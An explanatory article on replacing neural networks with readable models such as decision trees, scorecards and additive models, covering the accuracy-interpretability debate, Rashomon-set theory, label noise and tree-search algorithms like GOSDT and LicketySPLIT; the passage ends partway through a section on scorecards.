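# Replacing large neural networks with simpler interpretable models: methods, accuracy cost and deployed cases

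## What it means to replace a neural network with a simple model

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in numbers (the pixels of a picture, the entries on a loan form), multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the results to another layer that repeats the process. The last layer produces an output, such as the probability that a borrower will default. To set the weights, a training algorithm repeatedly compares the outputs with known outcomes from past cases and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Small networks have a few hundred weights and large ones have billions, and a single weight usually has no meaning on its own.

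An organisation deploys a model when it uses the model on new cases and the output affects what happens to someone. Replacing a deployed neural network means retiring it and using instead a model whose whole rule a person can read and follow. The replacement might be a short tree of yes/no questions, a scorecard that adds up small whole-number points, an additive model that sums one learned curve per feature (an input variable, such as age), a formula or a short program.

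Operators want a simpler model partly because it is easier to inspect and correct. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes how John Zech and colleagues found that their chest X-ray network was picking up on the word "portable" in the image, which identifies the type of X-ray machine and has nothing to do with the lungs. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) retells a case from Rich Caruana and colleagues in which a model predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, but triage based on the prediction would have withheld that treatment. In an additive model, a doctor can find the asthma term and delete it, whereas a network may spread the same pattern over thousands of weights.

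The remaining reasons are practical. A typical network needs at least one multiplication per weight for every prediction, which uses electricity and costs money at scale, while a scorecard needs a handful of additions. A battery-powered sensor may have a few kilobytes of memory and no connection to a server. Many operators don't need a readable model. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin, Chen and colleagues exempt low-stakes uses such as advertising, and tasks where a person can check the output afterwards, such as outlining the chambers of the heart on a scan.

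### Replacing a network versus explaining it

Suppose a lender uses a neural network to decide on loans and has to explain why it rejected an application. It can let the network keep making the decisions and add a post-hoc explanation, which is an approximate account of the network's output, produced by a separate method after training. The lender might then tell the applicant that the loan would have been approved if they had $1,000 less debt.

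*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes how such accounts can leave people stuck. A credit agency's notice praises a customer for using under 30% of the available credit and adds that lower is better. Another notice warns the same customer that having fewer than five open accounts looks risky. Both notices could be true of the score, but without the calculation nobody can weigh one against the other to decide whether the customer should open more accounts and borrow more, or borrow less. The obstacle in this example is secrecy, not complexity. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, reports using logistic regression, a weighted sum turned into a probability. If the lender used a large neural network instead, the applicant would not understand the calculation even if the lender published every weight.

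The other route is to let a readable model decide. Chen and colleagues built one from about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit lines, each with 23 features, to predict whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind within two years. The model groups related features, scores each group and combines the scores. One feature is an "external risk estimate", where higher is safer. An applicant with an estimate of 33 falls below all four of the model's thresholds (64, 71, 76 and 81) and collects points for each, plus a fixed negative amount:

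$$0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 - 1.094 = 1.799$$

An applicant with an estimate of 85 crosses no threshold and gets −1.094. The training procedure forbids negative points for falling below a threshold, so a better estimate can never raise the predicted risk. If an applicant is refused, this arithmetic is the reason. The model is still not fully transparent, because the external estimate comes from another scoring system that the applicant can't see. The model was a demonstration that won an award in a FICO competition, not a lender's working system.

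Rudin's main argument against explaining concerns fidelity, the rate at which an explanation's output agrees with the model's. An explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. An explanation that agrees 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user can't tell which ones. High fidelity also doesn't guarantee that the explanation shows how the model produces its outputs. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict re-arrest, with a linear model that included race. It concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. If so, ProPublica's model could match COMPAS's outputs and still misdescribe how COMPAS computes them.

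This argument works best against explanations that imitate the whole model. The claim about $1,000 of debt is different because the lender can check it by changing that one entry and running the network again to see whether the answer flips. Rudin objects that many different changes would flip the answer, and the lender doesn't know which is easiest for this applicant. Lipton is more favorable to post-hoc methods in general. A diagnostic model that points to similar past patients can help a doctor without revealing how it works.

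A simpler model built to resemble a trained neural network can explain the network or replace it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "explanation by simplification" for the family of post-hoc methods that build such models. The model is an explanation if the network keeps making the decisions, and its errors then mislead people about the network. Once the model makes the decisions itself, it is a replacement, and its accuracy matters much more than its agreement with the network.

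### Three senses of "interpretable"

Lipton separated three properties that people run together under this word.

*Simulatability* means that a person can work through every step from a model's inputs to its prediction in reasonable time. A person can easily do this with a rule list that Rudin prints in full. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

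*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation makes sense by itself. A model with forty curves can be decomposable, since the reader can study one curve at a time, but a model with only three inputs is not if one of them is an unexplained composite.

Lipton applies the term *algorithmic transparency* to the training algorithm. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on new datasets. Deep networks have no such guarantee. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the term to the path from input to output, and so counts as transparent methods like nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar stored cases. The table uses Lipton's meaning.

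| Simple model | Can a person do the whole computation? | Does each part make sense? | Do people understand what training will produce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short decision tree | Yes | Yes, each question is plain text | Not with the usual one-split-at-a-time method; an exact search can prove that no tree does better on its training objective |
| Scorecard | Yes, with a few additions | Yes, if the features do | Not if someone rounds off a larger model; yes with an exact search |
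| Additive model | Rarely, beyond a few features | Yes, one curve at a time | Depends on the method; the curves of an explainable boosting machine, built from many small trees, vary with the training settings |
| Short formula or program | Yes, perhaps with a calculator | Often, though a nested term may match nothing in the world | Usually not; most methods search through candidates with no guarantee of finding the best |

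These entries hold only while the model stays small. Lipton notes that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A tree's size can also be measured in more than one way. Billa and colleagues capped their standard trees at a depth of six, which allows up to 64 leaves, although any one case passes through at most six questions. A rejected applicant needs to see only those questions, while an auditor needs to see all the leaves. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues rank a tree lower on the scale as it grows, and they leave multi-layer networks and large collections of trees off the scale.

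Readability also depends on the reader. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) argue that the field has never agreed on a definition of interpretability. They propose that a model is interpretable to a user if the user, given the same inputs in familiar terms, would reason to the same answers. By this definition, interpretability comes in degrees, and a points table that is obvious to a loan officer can confuse an applicant. Interpretability is also hard to verify by checking every combination of inputs, because the number of combinations doubles with each yes/no feature.

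### Tabular data and the models that compete on it

All the simple models above need inputs that already mean something. In tabular data, each column has a meaning, such as age or number of past strokes. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the FICO competition entry that preceded Chen and colleagues' article, notes that its 23 loan features were each interpretable from the start, so the algorithm didn't have to construct its own representation. Images, sound and text are different. A single pixel, for example, means almost nothing by itself, so a photo classifier that used only a few pixels would be no easier to understand.

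Comparisons of models that predict yes/no outcomes often use the AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A credit model with an AUROC of 0.8 gives the defaulter the higher risk in 80% of random pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. The AUROC depends on who is in the sample. Rudin and colleagues cite a fertility-treatment model for which many obvious cases inflated the reported AUROC.

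On tabular data, the model in use is often a set of gradient-boosted trees rather than a neural network. Gradient boosting adds together the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each trained to reduce the error left by the earlier ones. These models are accurate and take little compute to run, and IE University's *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making* calls XGBoost, a popular version, a go-to tool in credit scoring. A scorecard that matches boosted trees therefore performs as well as a strong model, but not necessarily as well as the best available neural network.

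Tabular foundation models are a newer alternative. A developer trains a large network once on many tables. A user then gives it an entire training table and a new row, and it predicts the row's missing outcome. This requires no further training, but every prediction depends on both the large network and the supplied table.

A small, fast model is not necessarily readable. A network with 1,000 weights fits in about four kilobytes and runs on a very cheap chip, but nobody can follow how it reaches its outputs. Engineers can shrink a large network by deleting weights, storing them with fewer digits, or training a smaller network to copy it. These methods make the network cheaper to run but no easier to inspect. Readable models are also not always quick to train. In Billa and colleagues' tests, a method that searches for the best sparse trees took up to a hundred times longer to train than the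 standard method.

### The dispute over accuracy

Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician and co-inventor of the standard decision-tree algorithm CART, gave the classic statement of the pessimistic view in *Statistical Modeling* (2001): "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". He graded single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and random forests, which take a vote among many trees, F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. The forest had the lower error on all ten of his data sets, by widely varying margins. Error fell from 12.4% to 3.4% on letter recognition but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on a diabetes data set. He advised getting the accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards, which is in effect an argument for post-hoc explanation.

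Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Her claim covers only structured data with meaningful features, a limit that people who quote it tend to omit. Her article's main example of the myth is a figure from a 2016 funding announcement by DARPA, the American military's research agency, which shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. Rudin objects that the figure is not based on data and that its axes have no units. It is also unclear which algorithms would produce such a curve, and comparing a tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would hardly be fair.

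The same complaint applies to Breiman's evidence. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that his results show the weakness of CART, which picks its splits one at a time, rather than of decision trees in general. A better small tree may have existed, but no computer of the period could have found it. Rudin attributes the success of simple models largely to noise in the outcomes, and accepts that complex networks dominate in vision and language.

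Rudin also rejects the usual practice of comparing algorithms on a fixed data set. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team gained more by reading a model, spotting mistakes in the records and repairing the data. This is a good reason to build a readable model during development, but a weaker reason to deploy one, since a team could then train a network on the repaired data.

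Part of the disagreement is over what counts as interpretable. Rudin and colleagues accept that accuracy almost always trades off against sparsity, particularly for extremely small models, but they deny that it generally trades off against interpretability. Their interpretable models for images are neural networks, some of which classify a bird by comparing parts of the photo with stored examples. A person can look at those comparisons but can't carry out the computation. So even if they are right that interpretable vision models lose no accuracy, that doesn't show that a short decision tree or a scorecard could classify images as accurately.

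Others expect the answer to vary with the task. INSEAD's *AI can be both accurate and transparent* (2023) describes tests of many models on nearly 100 data sets. Using a more explainable model did not reduce accuracy in about 70% of cases, but it did in the remaining 30% or so.

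## Judging in advance whether a simple model can match the network

Finding the best simple model can take far more computation than training a complex one. Once a developer limits the number of leaves in a tree or requires whole-number points, the search usually becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large case. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) argues that practitioners often don't attempt the search because they have no assurance that it will succeed. The paper asks whether it is possible to show that an accurate simple model probably exists before looking for one. Its answer mainly concerns tabular data, and later work by the same group links that answer to how unpredictable the outcome is.

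### How noise limits the network's advantage

Label noise is variation in the outcome that the available features cannot predict. Two borrowers may submit identical applications, and one of them then loses a job and defaults. Suppose that the best possible rule, given the features, still gets 20% of cases wrong. No model of any size can then expect to exceed 80% accuracy on new cases. If a scorecard reaches 79%, a network has at most one point left to gain. (The 20% here counts unavoidable errors. If 20% of outcomes were coin flips instead, a guess would be right half the time and the ceiling would be 90%.)

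Noise also narrows the gaps between models. Suppose that chance flips each label with probability $\rho$, regardless of the features. By a formula that Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) derive in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, a model whose error on clean labels is $e$ has an expected error on the noisy labels of

$$e_{\text{noisy}} = (1 - 2\rho)\,e + \rho$$

With $\rho = 0.2$, a network with no error on clean labels has an error of 20% on noisy labels, and a simple model with 5% error on clean labels has an error of 23%. The gap shrinks from five points to three, which may still matter a great deal to a hospital. The formula also doesn't show that a simple model with 5% clean error exists.

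### Rashomon sets and why they may contain simple models

Breiman borrowed the name "Rashomon effect" from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one killing. He used it for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set makes the idea exact. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a class of models, such as all trees up to depth five. Let $\hat{L}(f)$ be the error of model $f$ on the training data, and let $\hat{f}$ be the model in the class with the lowest error. For a chosen margin $\theta$, the set is

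$$\hat{R}_{set}(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \}$$

If the best tree has an error of 27% and $\theta$ is 0.01, the set contains every tree in the class with an error of 28% or less. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the set:

$$\text{Rashomon ratio} = \frac{\text{number of models in the Rashomon set}}{\text{number of models in the whole class}}$$

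For models with continuous weights, volumes take the place of counts.

Semenova and colleagues consider a simple class inside a complex one, such as scorecards inside the class of all linear models. Suppose that at least one scorecard is within a margin $\gamma$ of the best linear model on new data. A developer who searches only the scorecards then loses little. With probability at least $1 - \epsilon$, the training error of the best scorecard satisfies

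$$\hat{L}(\hat{f}_1) \le L(f_2^*) + \gamma + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\epsilon)}{2n}}$$

where $L(f_2^*)$ is the best linear model's error on new data and $n$ is the number of training rows. With 10,000 rows and 99% confidence, the last term adds about 1.5 percentage points.

This guarantee assumes that a good scorecard exists. One argument for the assumption treats the simple models as a random sample of the complex class. If 0.0053% of the complex class is good and the simple class has 100,000 members, about five of them should be good, and the chance that none is good is about 0.5%. Semenova and colleagues admit that the random draw is artificial. The good share they measured was also far below 0.0053%. Even the large values in their experiments were around $10^{-37}$ percent, so a random sample would need more than $10^{39}$ simple models to be likely to include a good one.

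Their more realistic argument assumes that every good complex model has a simple model near it, meaning that the two models' outputs differ by at most $\delta$ on average. It also assumes that a small change in outputs causes only a small change in error. If we fill the Rashomon set with as many non-overlapping balls of radius $\delta$ as will fit, every ball contains a simple model, because the model at its centre has one within $\delta$. These simple models are all different because the balls don't overlap. A larger set has room for more balls and so contains more simple models.

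This argument depends mainly on the closeness condition. If every good complex model has a simple model close to it, the best one does too, so an accurate simple model exists even if the set is small. If the set is large, there are many to choose from. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, call the condition reasonable because shallow trees approximate deeper ones and a single deep tree can reproduce any collection of boosted trees. But that single tree may be much too deep to read, and whether a tree with ten leaves comes close to the boosted trees depends on the data set.

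Semenova and colleagues therefore ran logistic regression, CART decision trees, random forests, gradient-boosted trees and support vector machines on 38 public classification data sets. They estimated each Rashomon ratio by sampling 250,000 trees of depth seven for each split of the data, with a margin of five points. Whenever the ratio was large, the five algorithms' training accuracies were within about five points of each other, and each model did about as well on new data as on its training data. The reverse did not always hold, since all five algorithms did well on a data set of banknote measurements although its ratio was small. Five points is a loose standard for replacing a network, because a lender or a hospital might reject a model that was four points worse.

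### From noise to a smaller model class

The 2022 work did not explain why large Rashomon sets are common. In 2023, Semenova and colleagues proposed a four-step explanation that starts with noise.

Label noise makes a model's measured error less certain. For a model with error $e$, the variance of a single right-or-wrong result is $e(1-e)$, so a model with 5% error has a variance of 0.0475. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels raises the error to 23% and the variance to 0.177. On a sample of 1,000 cases, this raises the standard error of the measured error rate from about 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points.

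This uncertainty leads to worse generalization, meaning a bigger gap between performance on training data and on new data. When an algorithm picks the model with the lowest training error, that low error is partly due to chance, and more so when the data are noisier. Semenova and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap. The bound's main term grows with the standard deviation of the loss and shrinks with the square root of the number of rows. In experiments on four real data sets, they fixed the depth of a CART tree and flipped up to 25% of the labels at random, and the gap widened as the noise increased.

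In the third step, the analyst notices the gap and responds. A common check is cross-validation, in which the analyst repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. Semenova and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the depth of decision trees and the number of trees in gradient boosting. Both fell as they added noise. The simpler class performs better on held-out data here, so the analyst loses no accuracy by switching to it.

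The fourth step is that simpler classes have larger Rashomon ratios. Adding a level to a tree multiplies the number of possible trees, and most of the new ones split on useless features, so the number of bad trees grows faster than the number of good ones. Semenova and colleagues prove this for full trees under two assumptions about the features and leaves. They also computed ratios on 19 data sets. They used trees of depth one to seven on 14 of them and linear models with one to four non-zero weights on six, with at least one data set used for both. The ratios fell as the models became more complex. A larger share of good models in the class gives the analyst a better chance of finding an even simpler one among them.

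The third step matters more than the fourth. A Rashomon ratio compares models with the best member of their own class, so a class of tiny trees could have a high ratio because all its members are about equally poor. Only the cross-validation result compares simple models with complex ones. But that result doesn't guarantee a readable model, since a boosted model cut from 150 trees to 40 is simpler but still unreadable. The pressure to simplify also weakens with more data. With a hundred times as many rows, the main term of the bound falls to a tenth of its size, and a complex model can pick up weak patterns despite the noise. The largest data set in the 2023 experiments had 10,459 rows, and several had fewer than 300.

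In a separate experiment with the model class fixed at sparse trees of depth four, adding noise to 12 data sets increased the number of trees in the Rashomon set on average. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets is supported more by experiments than by tight mathematical bounds.

### What TreeFARMS enumerates

Counting the good trees requires an algorithm that can find all of them. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) introduced one, TreeFARMS, in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*. Ten yes/no features allow more than $9 \times 10^{20}$ trees of depth four or less, so checking each tree is out of the question. TreeFARMS gives each tree $t$ a score that combines its error $\ell(t)$ with a penalty $\lambda$ for each of its $H_t$ leaves:

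$$Obj(t) = \ell(t) + \lambda H_t$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra leaf must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. TreeFARMS finds every tree whose score is within a margin chosen by the user, such as 10% above the best score. It builds trees piece by piece and calculates the best score any completion of each unfinished tree could reach. If that score is outside the margin, it discards the tree and all its extensions.

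On Monk-2, a small benchmark data set, TreeFARMS found about $10^8$ trees in 46 seconds, while a Bayesian method that samples trees found 488 different ones in the same time. On the COMPAS re-arrest data, a margin of 15% and a penalty of 0.005 gave about $10^{12}$ trees. A user can search such a collection for a tree that avoids a particular feature, or one that never lowers the predicted risk as the number of prior offences rises.

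TreeFARMS compares each tree with the best sparse tree, not with a larger model, so these counts don't show that a sparse tree can match a network. Monk-2 has a hundred million nearly optimal sparse trees, yet Semenova and colleagues report that their five algorithms performed very differently on it. To learn whether a sparse tree is good enough, a developer still has to compare the best one with the network on new data.

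### Where the argument fails

The relation between noise and the size of the Rashomon set is less regular than the four steps suggest. In 2022, Semenova and colleagues studied an artificial problem with two equally common classes and one feature, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. Each model is a single cut-off on that feature. They calculated that the Rashomon set was smallest when the centres of the curves were about two standard deviations apart, where the best cut-off is right 84% of the time. Moving the curves closer together, which adds noise, enlarged the set, but so did moving them farther apart. If the best cut-off in this problem were right 95% of the time, adding noise would therefore shrink the set at first.

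Clean data can have a large set of accurate models if the classes are far apart, because almost any sensible boundary separates them. The set can be extremely small if a complicated function determines the labels without any noise. Rudin and colleagues conclude in their 2024 article that a simple model trained to copy a network will usually lose fidelity, because the network is itself a complicated function without noise, always giving the same output for the same input. This holds even on problems where a simple model trained on the real outcomes would predict them as well as the network does.

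A large set of good models also need not include one that a person can read. Rudin and colleagues cite work by Alexander D'Amour and others on medical imaging and language models, in which changing only the random starting point of training could dramatically change how the final model behaved. Many models did about equally well on these tasks, which is the Rashomon effect, but all of them were large networks. Similarly, a noisy outcome doesn't guarantee that a simple model can match the network. Whether a patient will have a heart attack within five years is noisy, but if the only input is a scan, no short formula over the pixels is likely to come close to a good network, so the closeness condition probably fails.

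The most serious practical limit is that the amount of noise depends on which features the model has. Semenova and colleagues use re-arrest as an example of a noisy outcome because it depends on events such as whether a person enters a job training programme. If the agency recorded those events, some of that noise would become predictable. A scorecard that reaches 79% against an 80% ceiling is therefore close to the best possible model only for the existing columns. A network that also uses case notes or images has a different ceiling. Sometimes a developer can add the useful part of the notes to the scorecard as a new column, and the scorecard then catches up, but it may not if nobody can identify what the network is using from the notes.

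Rudin made a narrower version of the claim in the 2025 article on Breiman, arguing that very sparse models perform about as well as complicated ones on most tabular problems with noisy outcomes. There must be enough noise to produce a Rashomon effect, and the simple model class must be able to represent the functions in the complex class well enough. Rudin excludes computer vision and language processing as problems without noise, reasoning that a picture containing a chair always contains a chair.

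One practical example Rudin gives is the New York grid project, where boosting and support vector machines predicted manhole fires and explosions no better than logistic regression. Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), reported a similar result in a published comment on Breiman's 2001 paper. All his models with between 27 and 36 features performed the same on test data, and his scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that the case was an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm. Hoadley's network was tiny by present standards, so the comparison is weak evidence about current networks. Rudin also writes that complex networks cannot make progress on noisy problems. The theory supports that claim only where a simple model is already close to the best achievable accuracy, which someone has to check for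 each problem.

### Checks to run before building

Three inexpensive checks help a team decide whether to start the search. None of them needs a finished simple model.

One way to judge this in advance is to measure how often identical cases have different outcomes. If ten loan applicants have the same entries in every column and three of them default, any model that uses only those columns must get at least three of the ten wrong. Xin and colleagues use this fact to speed up TreeFARMS. A developer can also add up the minority outcomes over all groups of identical rows and divide by the total number of rows. No model, including the network, can have a lower error rate than this on that data set.

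Small groups of identical rows make the labels look less noisy than they are. If chance flips 20% of labels, the labels will differ in $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 32\%$ of identical pairs. Counting one unavoidable error per differing pair gives a minimum error of only 16%, so it is better to calculate the flip rate from the 32%. Rows without a match add nothing to the estimate, and tables with many finely measured columns have few matches. Grouping ages into ten-year bands creates more, but the minimum error then applies only to models that use the bands instead of exact ages. Where people assign the labels, as when doctors grade scans, a second person can label a sample independently. Comparing the two sets of labels measures mistakes that better labelling could remove, rather than uncertainty about the future.

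The second check is to compare a linear model, such as logistic regression, with gradient-boosted trees and the existing network on held-out data. Semenova and colleagues recommend looking at the spread between several algorithms, and Rudin and colleagues advise setting a baseline with complex models before trying to match it with simple ones. If logistic regression matches the others, the team already has an accurate additive model, and the only remaining problem is its length. If it is less accurate, another simple model may still match them. For example, an additive model with curves can represent a risk that falls with age and then levels off, which a linear model can't. The test set also has to be large enough to detect the gap. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points on 1,000 cases and 0.4 on 10,000, although comparing both models on the same cases gives a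 more precise estimate of the difference.

The third check is a learning curve. The developer trains the linear model and the boosted trees on a tenth of the data, then a quarter, then half, then all of it, and plots their accuracy on the same held-out cases. If both curves flatten at the same level, the features probably contain little more predictive information, and a simple model has a good chance of matching the network. If the boosted trees are still improving after the linear model has stopped, a simple replacement that looks adequate today may fall behind as the organisation collects more records. When both curves are flat, the remaining errors may be due to chance or to a missing feature. To find out which, the developer has to add a plausible new feature, such as recent job loss in the loan example, and see whether both curves rise.

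## Training decision trees, scorecards, additive models and formulas

If the early checks are encouraging, the developer picks a kind of simple model and trains it. The most direct approach is to ignore the network and fit the model to the original records and their real outcomes. The small weight adjustments that train a network don't work for most simple models, because these models are built from discrete choices, such as whether a tree includes a question about age or whether a scorecard item is worth two points or three. Some training algorithms work quickly by making each choice without considering later ones. Others search systematically, which takes longer but finds better models.

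### Decision trees: greedy and exact search

All cases that reach the same leaf of a decision tree get the same prediction. CART grows the tree from the top, trying every available question on the whole training set and keeping the one that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed in their outcomes. Its usual measure of mixing is the Gini impurity, the chance that two random draws from a group have different outcomes. CART repeats this within each group until a stopping rule applies, such as a minimum number of cases per leaf.

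CART is fast because it never revisits a split, but this also means it can miss good trees. Suppose an outcome is positive when exactly one of two yes/no features is true, and all four combinations are equally common. Splitting on either feature alone leaves both groups half positive, so CART may stop or split on an irrelevant feature, even though a tree that splits on both features makes no errors. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some data a greedy tree, such as CART's, barely beats guessing even though another tree of the same depth is almost perfect. The gap is usually smaller on real data. In the comparisons the paper cites, optimal trees were one to two percentage points more accurate than greedy ones on average, and up to ten points more accurate on some data sets.

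Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, introduced GOSDT, which looks for the best whole tree instead of the best next question. It minimizes the same score that TreeFARMS later used, the error rate plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each leaf. With a penalty of 0.01, compare a tree that has 8 leaves and 28% error with one that has 6 leaves and 29% error:

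$$0.28 + 0.01 \times 8 = 0.36 \qquad\qquad 0.29 + 0.01 \times 6 = 0.35$$

The smaller tree has the better score because the two extra leaves remove only one point of error, and they would have to remove more than two to offset the penalty. With a penalty of 0.004, the larger tree scores better, at 0.312 against 0.314. The choice of tree therefore depends on the penalty, which developers usually set by cross-validation.

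Like TreeFARMS, GOSDT prunes its search with a method called branch and bound. Suppose the best tree so far scores 0.35, and the search reaches an unfinished tree with four leaves, two of which are final. If those two leaves already misclassify 32% of all cases, the tree can't score below 0.32 + 0.04 = 0.36, where 0.04 is the penalty for having four leaves, even if later questions sort the other two leaves perfectly. GOSDT therefore discards it and every tree that would grow from it.

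The same arithmetic gives other bounds. No tree with more than 35 leaves can beat a score of 0.35, since the penalty alone would exceed it. Splitting a leaf is not worthwhile if its errors amount to less than 1% of all cases. Asking "over 60?" and then "smoker?" leads to the same group of people as asking in the opposite order, so GOSDT finds the best subtree for that group once and reuses it.

Throughout the search, GOSDT keeps an upper limit (the best score found) and a lower limit (a score that no tree can beat). When the two meet, it has proved that its tree is optimal. If the user stops it early, it reports the remaining gap. CART gives no such information, so a user with a poor CART tree can't tell whether the data or the algorithm is at fault. GOSDT's proof applies only to the training data, the chosen penalty and the yes/no questions that the developer supplied. It doesn't guarantee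 the best tree for new cases.

A column with 5,000 distinct values allows 4,999 different threshold questions, and every additional question multiplies the number of possible trees. Some earlier exact methods considered only thresholds that separate a positive case from a neighbouring negative one. Lin and colleagues constructed a data set on which this restriction lowers the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

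Later versions of GOSDT take their thresholds from a larger model. The developer trains boosted trees with one split each, then keeps only the thresholds that matter most in those trees. Babbar and colleagues tried this on 2,000-row samples from each of four data sets. It cut the number of yes/no features from 3,000–5,000 to 40–60, with almost no change in the training score. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) tested GOSDT with thresholds chosen this way on re-arrest and credit data, where it generally reached the same accuracy sooner than a commercial product for optimal trees.

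### LicketySPLIT and near-optimal trees

GOSDT easily handles tens of thousands of rows, but its running time rises steeply with the number of features and the depth of the tree. Babbar and colleagues looked for parts of the tree where exact search is unnecessary. They used TreeFARMS to list the near-optimal trees for six data sets, then checked how often each split was the one a greedy algorithm would have picked. Splits closer to the leaves generally matched the greedy choice more often. This makes sense, since a poor split at the root affects every case, whereas one near the leaves affects few cases and few later splits.

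The SPLIT algorithm searches thoroughly at the top of a decision tree and greedily in the lower levels. For trees of depth five, it tries every combination of questions in the first two levels, completes each candidate greedily and keeps the best. Then it replaces the greedy subtrees with optimal ones.

LicketySPLIT goes further and looks only one question ahead. For each possible first question, it divides the data, grows a greedy tree on each side and adds up the two scores. It keeps the question with the lowest total, discards the greedy trees and repeats the process on each side. This solves the two-feature puzzle that CART cannot, because once the data are split on the first feature, the second separates the outcomes perfectly. Looking one question ahead is not enough when the outcome depends on whether an odd number of three features are true, because each side of the first split is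 then the two-feature puzzle again, and no single question helps a greedy tree separate the outcomes.

LicketySPLIT's running time grows in proportion to $nk^2d^2$, where $n$ is the number of rows, $k$ the number of yes/no features and $d$ the maximum depth. An exact search may involve on the order of $(2k)^d$ subproblems. With 60 features and a depth of five, $k^2d^2$ is 90,000 and $(2k)^d$ is about 25 billion. On a data set of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., GOSDT took roughly 1,000 seconds, SPLIT about 10 and LicketySPLIT about one. LicketySPLIT's trees could still score within 0.001 of the optimum.

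However, LicketySPLIT can't measure how far its tree is from the best one. This hardly matters for most replacements, because a tiny training advantage isn't worth much. Babbar and colleagues found that the less exhaustive search sometimes scored better on new data. A team that needs a certificate of optimality, perhaps for a regulator, can develop the tree with LicketySPLIT and run GOSDT once at the end. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) builds on LicketySPLIT with an algorithm that uses its lookahead by default to collect sets of near-optimal trees. With reworked code, this algorithm often finishes in much less time than one call to the original LicketySPLIT took.

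Trees handle interactions well, where the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, a question about pregnancy can be limited to the branch for women under 50. But trees are an inefficient way to add up separate effects. If five unrelated yes/no factors each raise a risk by a different amount, a tree needs 32 leaves to give every combination its own risk, while a scorecard needs five lines. A tree with six leaves can also produce only six different risks, so many people tie when ranked by risk.

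Rare outcomes cause another difficulty. If 2% of borrowers default, a tree with a single leaf that predicts "no default" has an error of only 2%. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, a second leaf would have to remove half of those errors to be worth adding. The developer can use a smaller penalty or change the objective. GOSDT can minimize balanced error, which gives defaulters and repayers equal total weight, or optimize a version of the AUROC directly.

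### Scorecards and the trouble with rounding

Doctors use a scorecard called CHADS₂ to estimate the stroke risk of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 0 means a risk of 1.9%, and a total of 6 means 18.2%. A panel of experts chose these features and points, according to *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016). Training algorithms try to learn such scorecards from data.

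A scorecard is a logistic regression whose weights are small whole numbers. If $x_j$ is 1 when feature $j$ is present and 0 otherwise, $w_j$ is its number of points and $w_0$ is a constant, the risk is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots)}}$$

Each point multiplies the odds, meaning the chance that the outcome happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, by $e$, or about 2.7.

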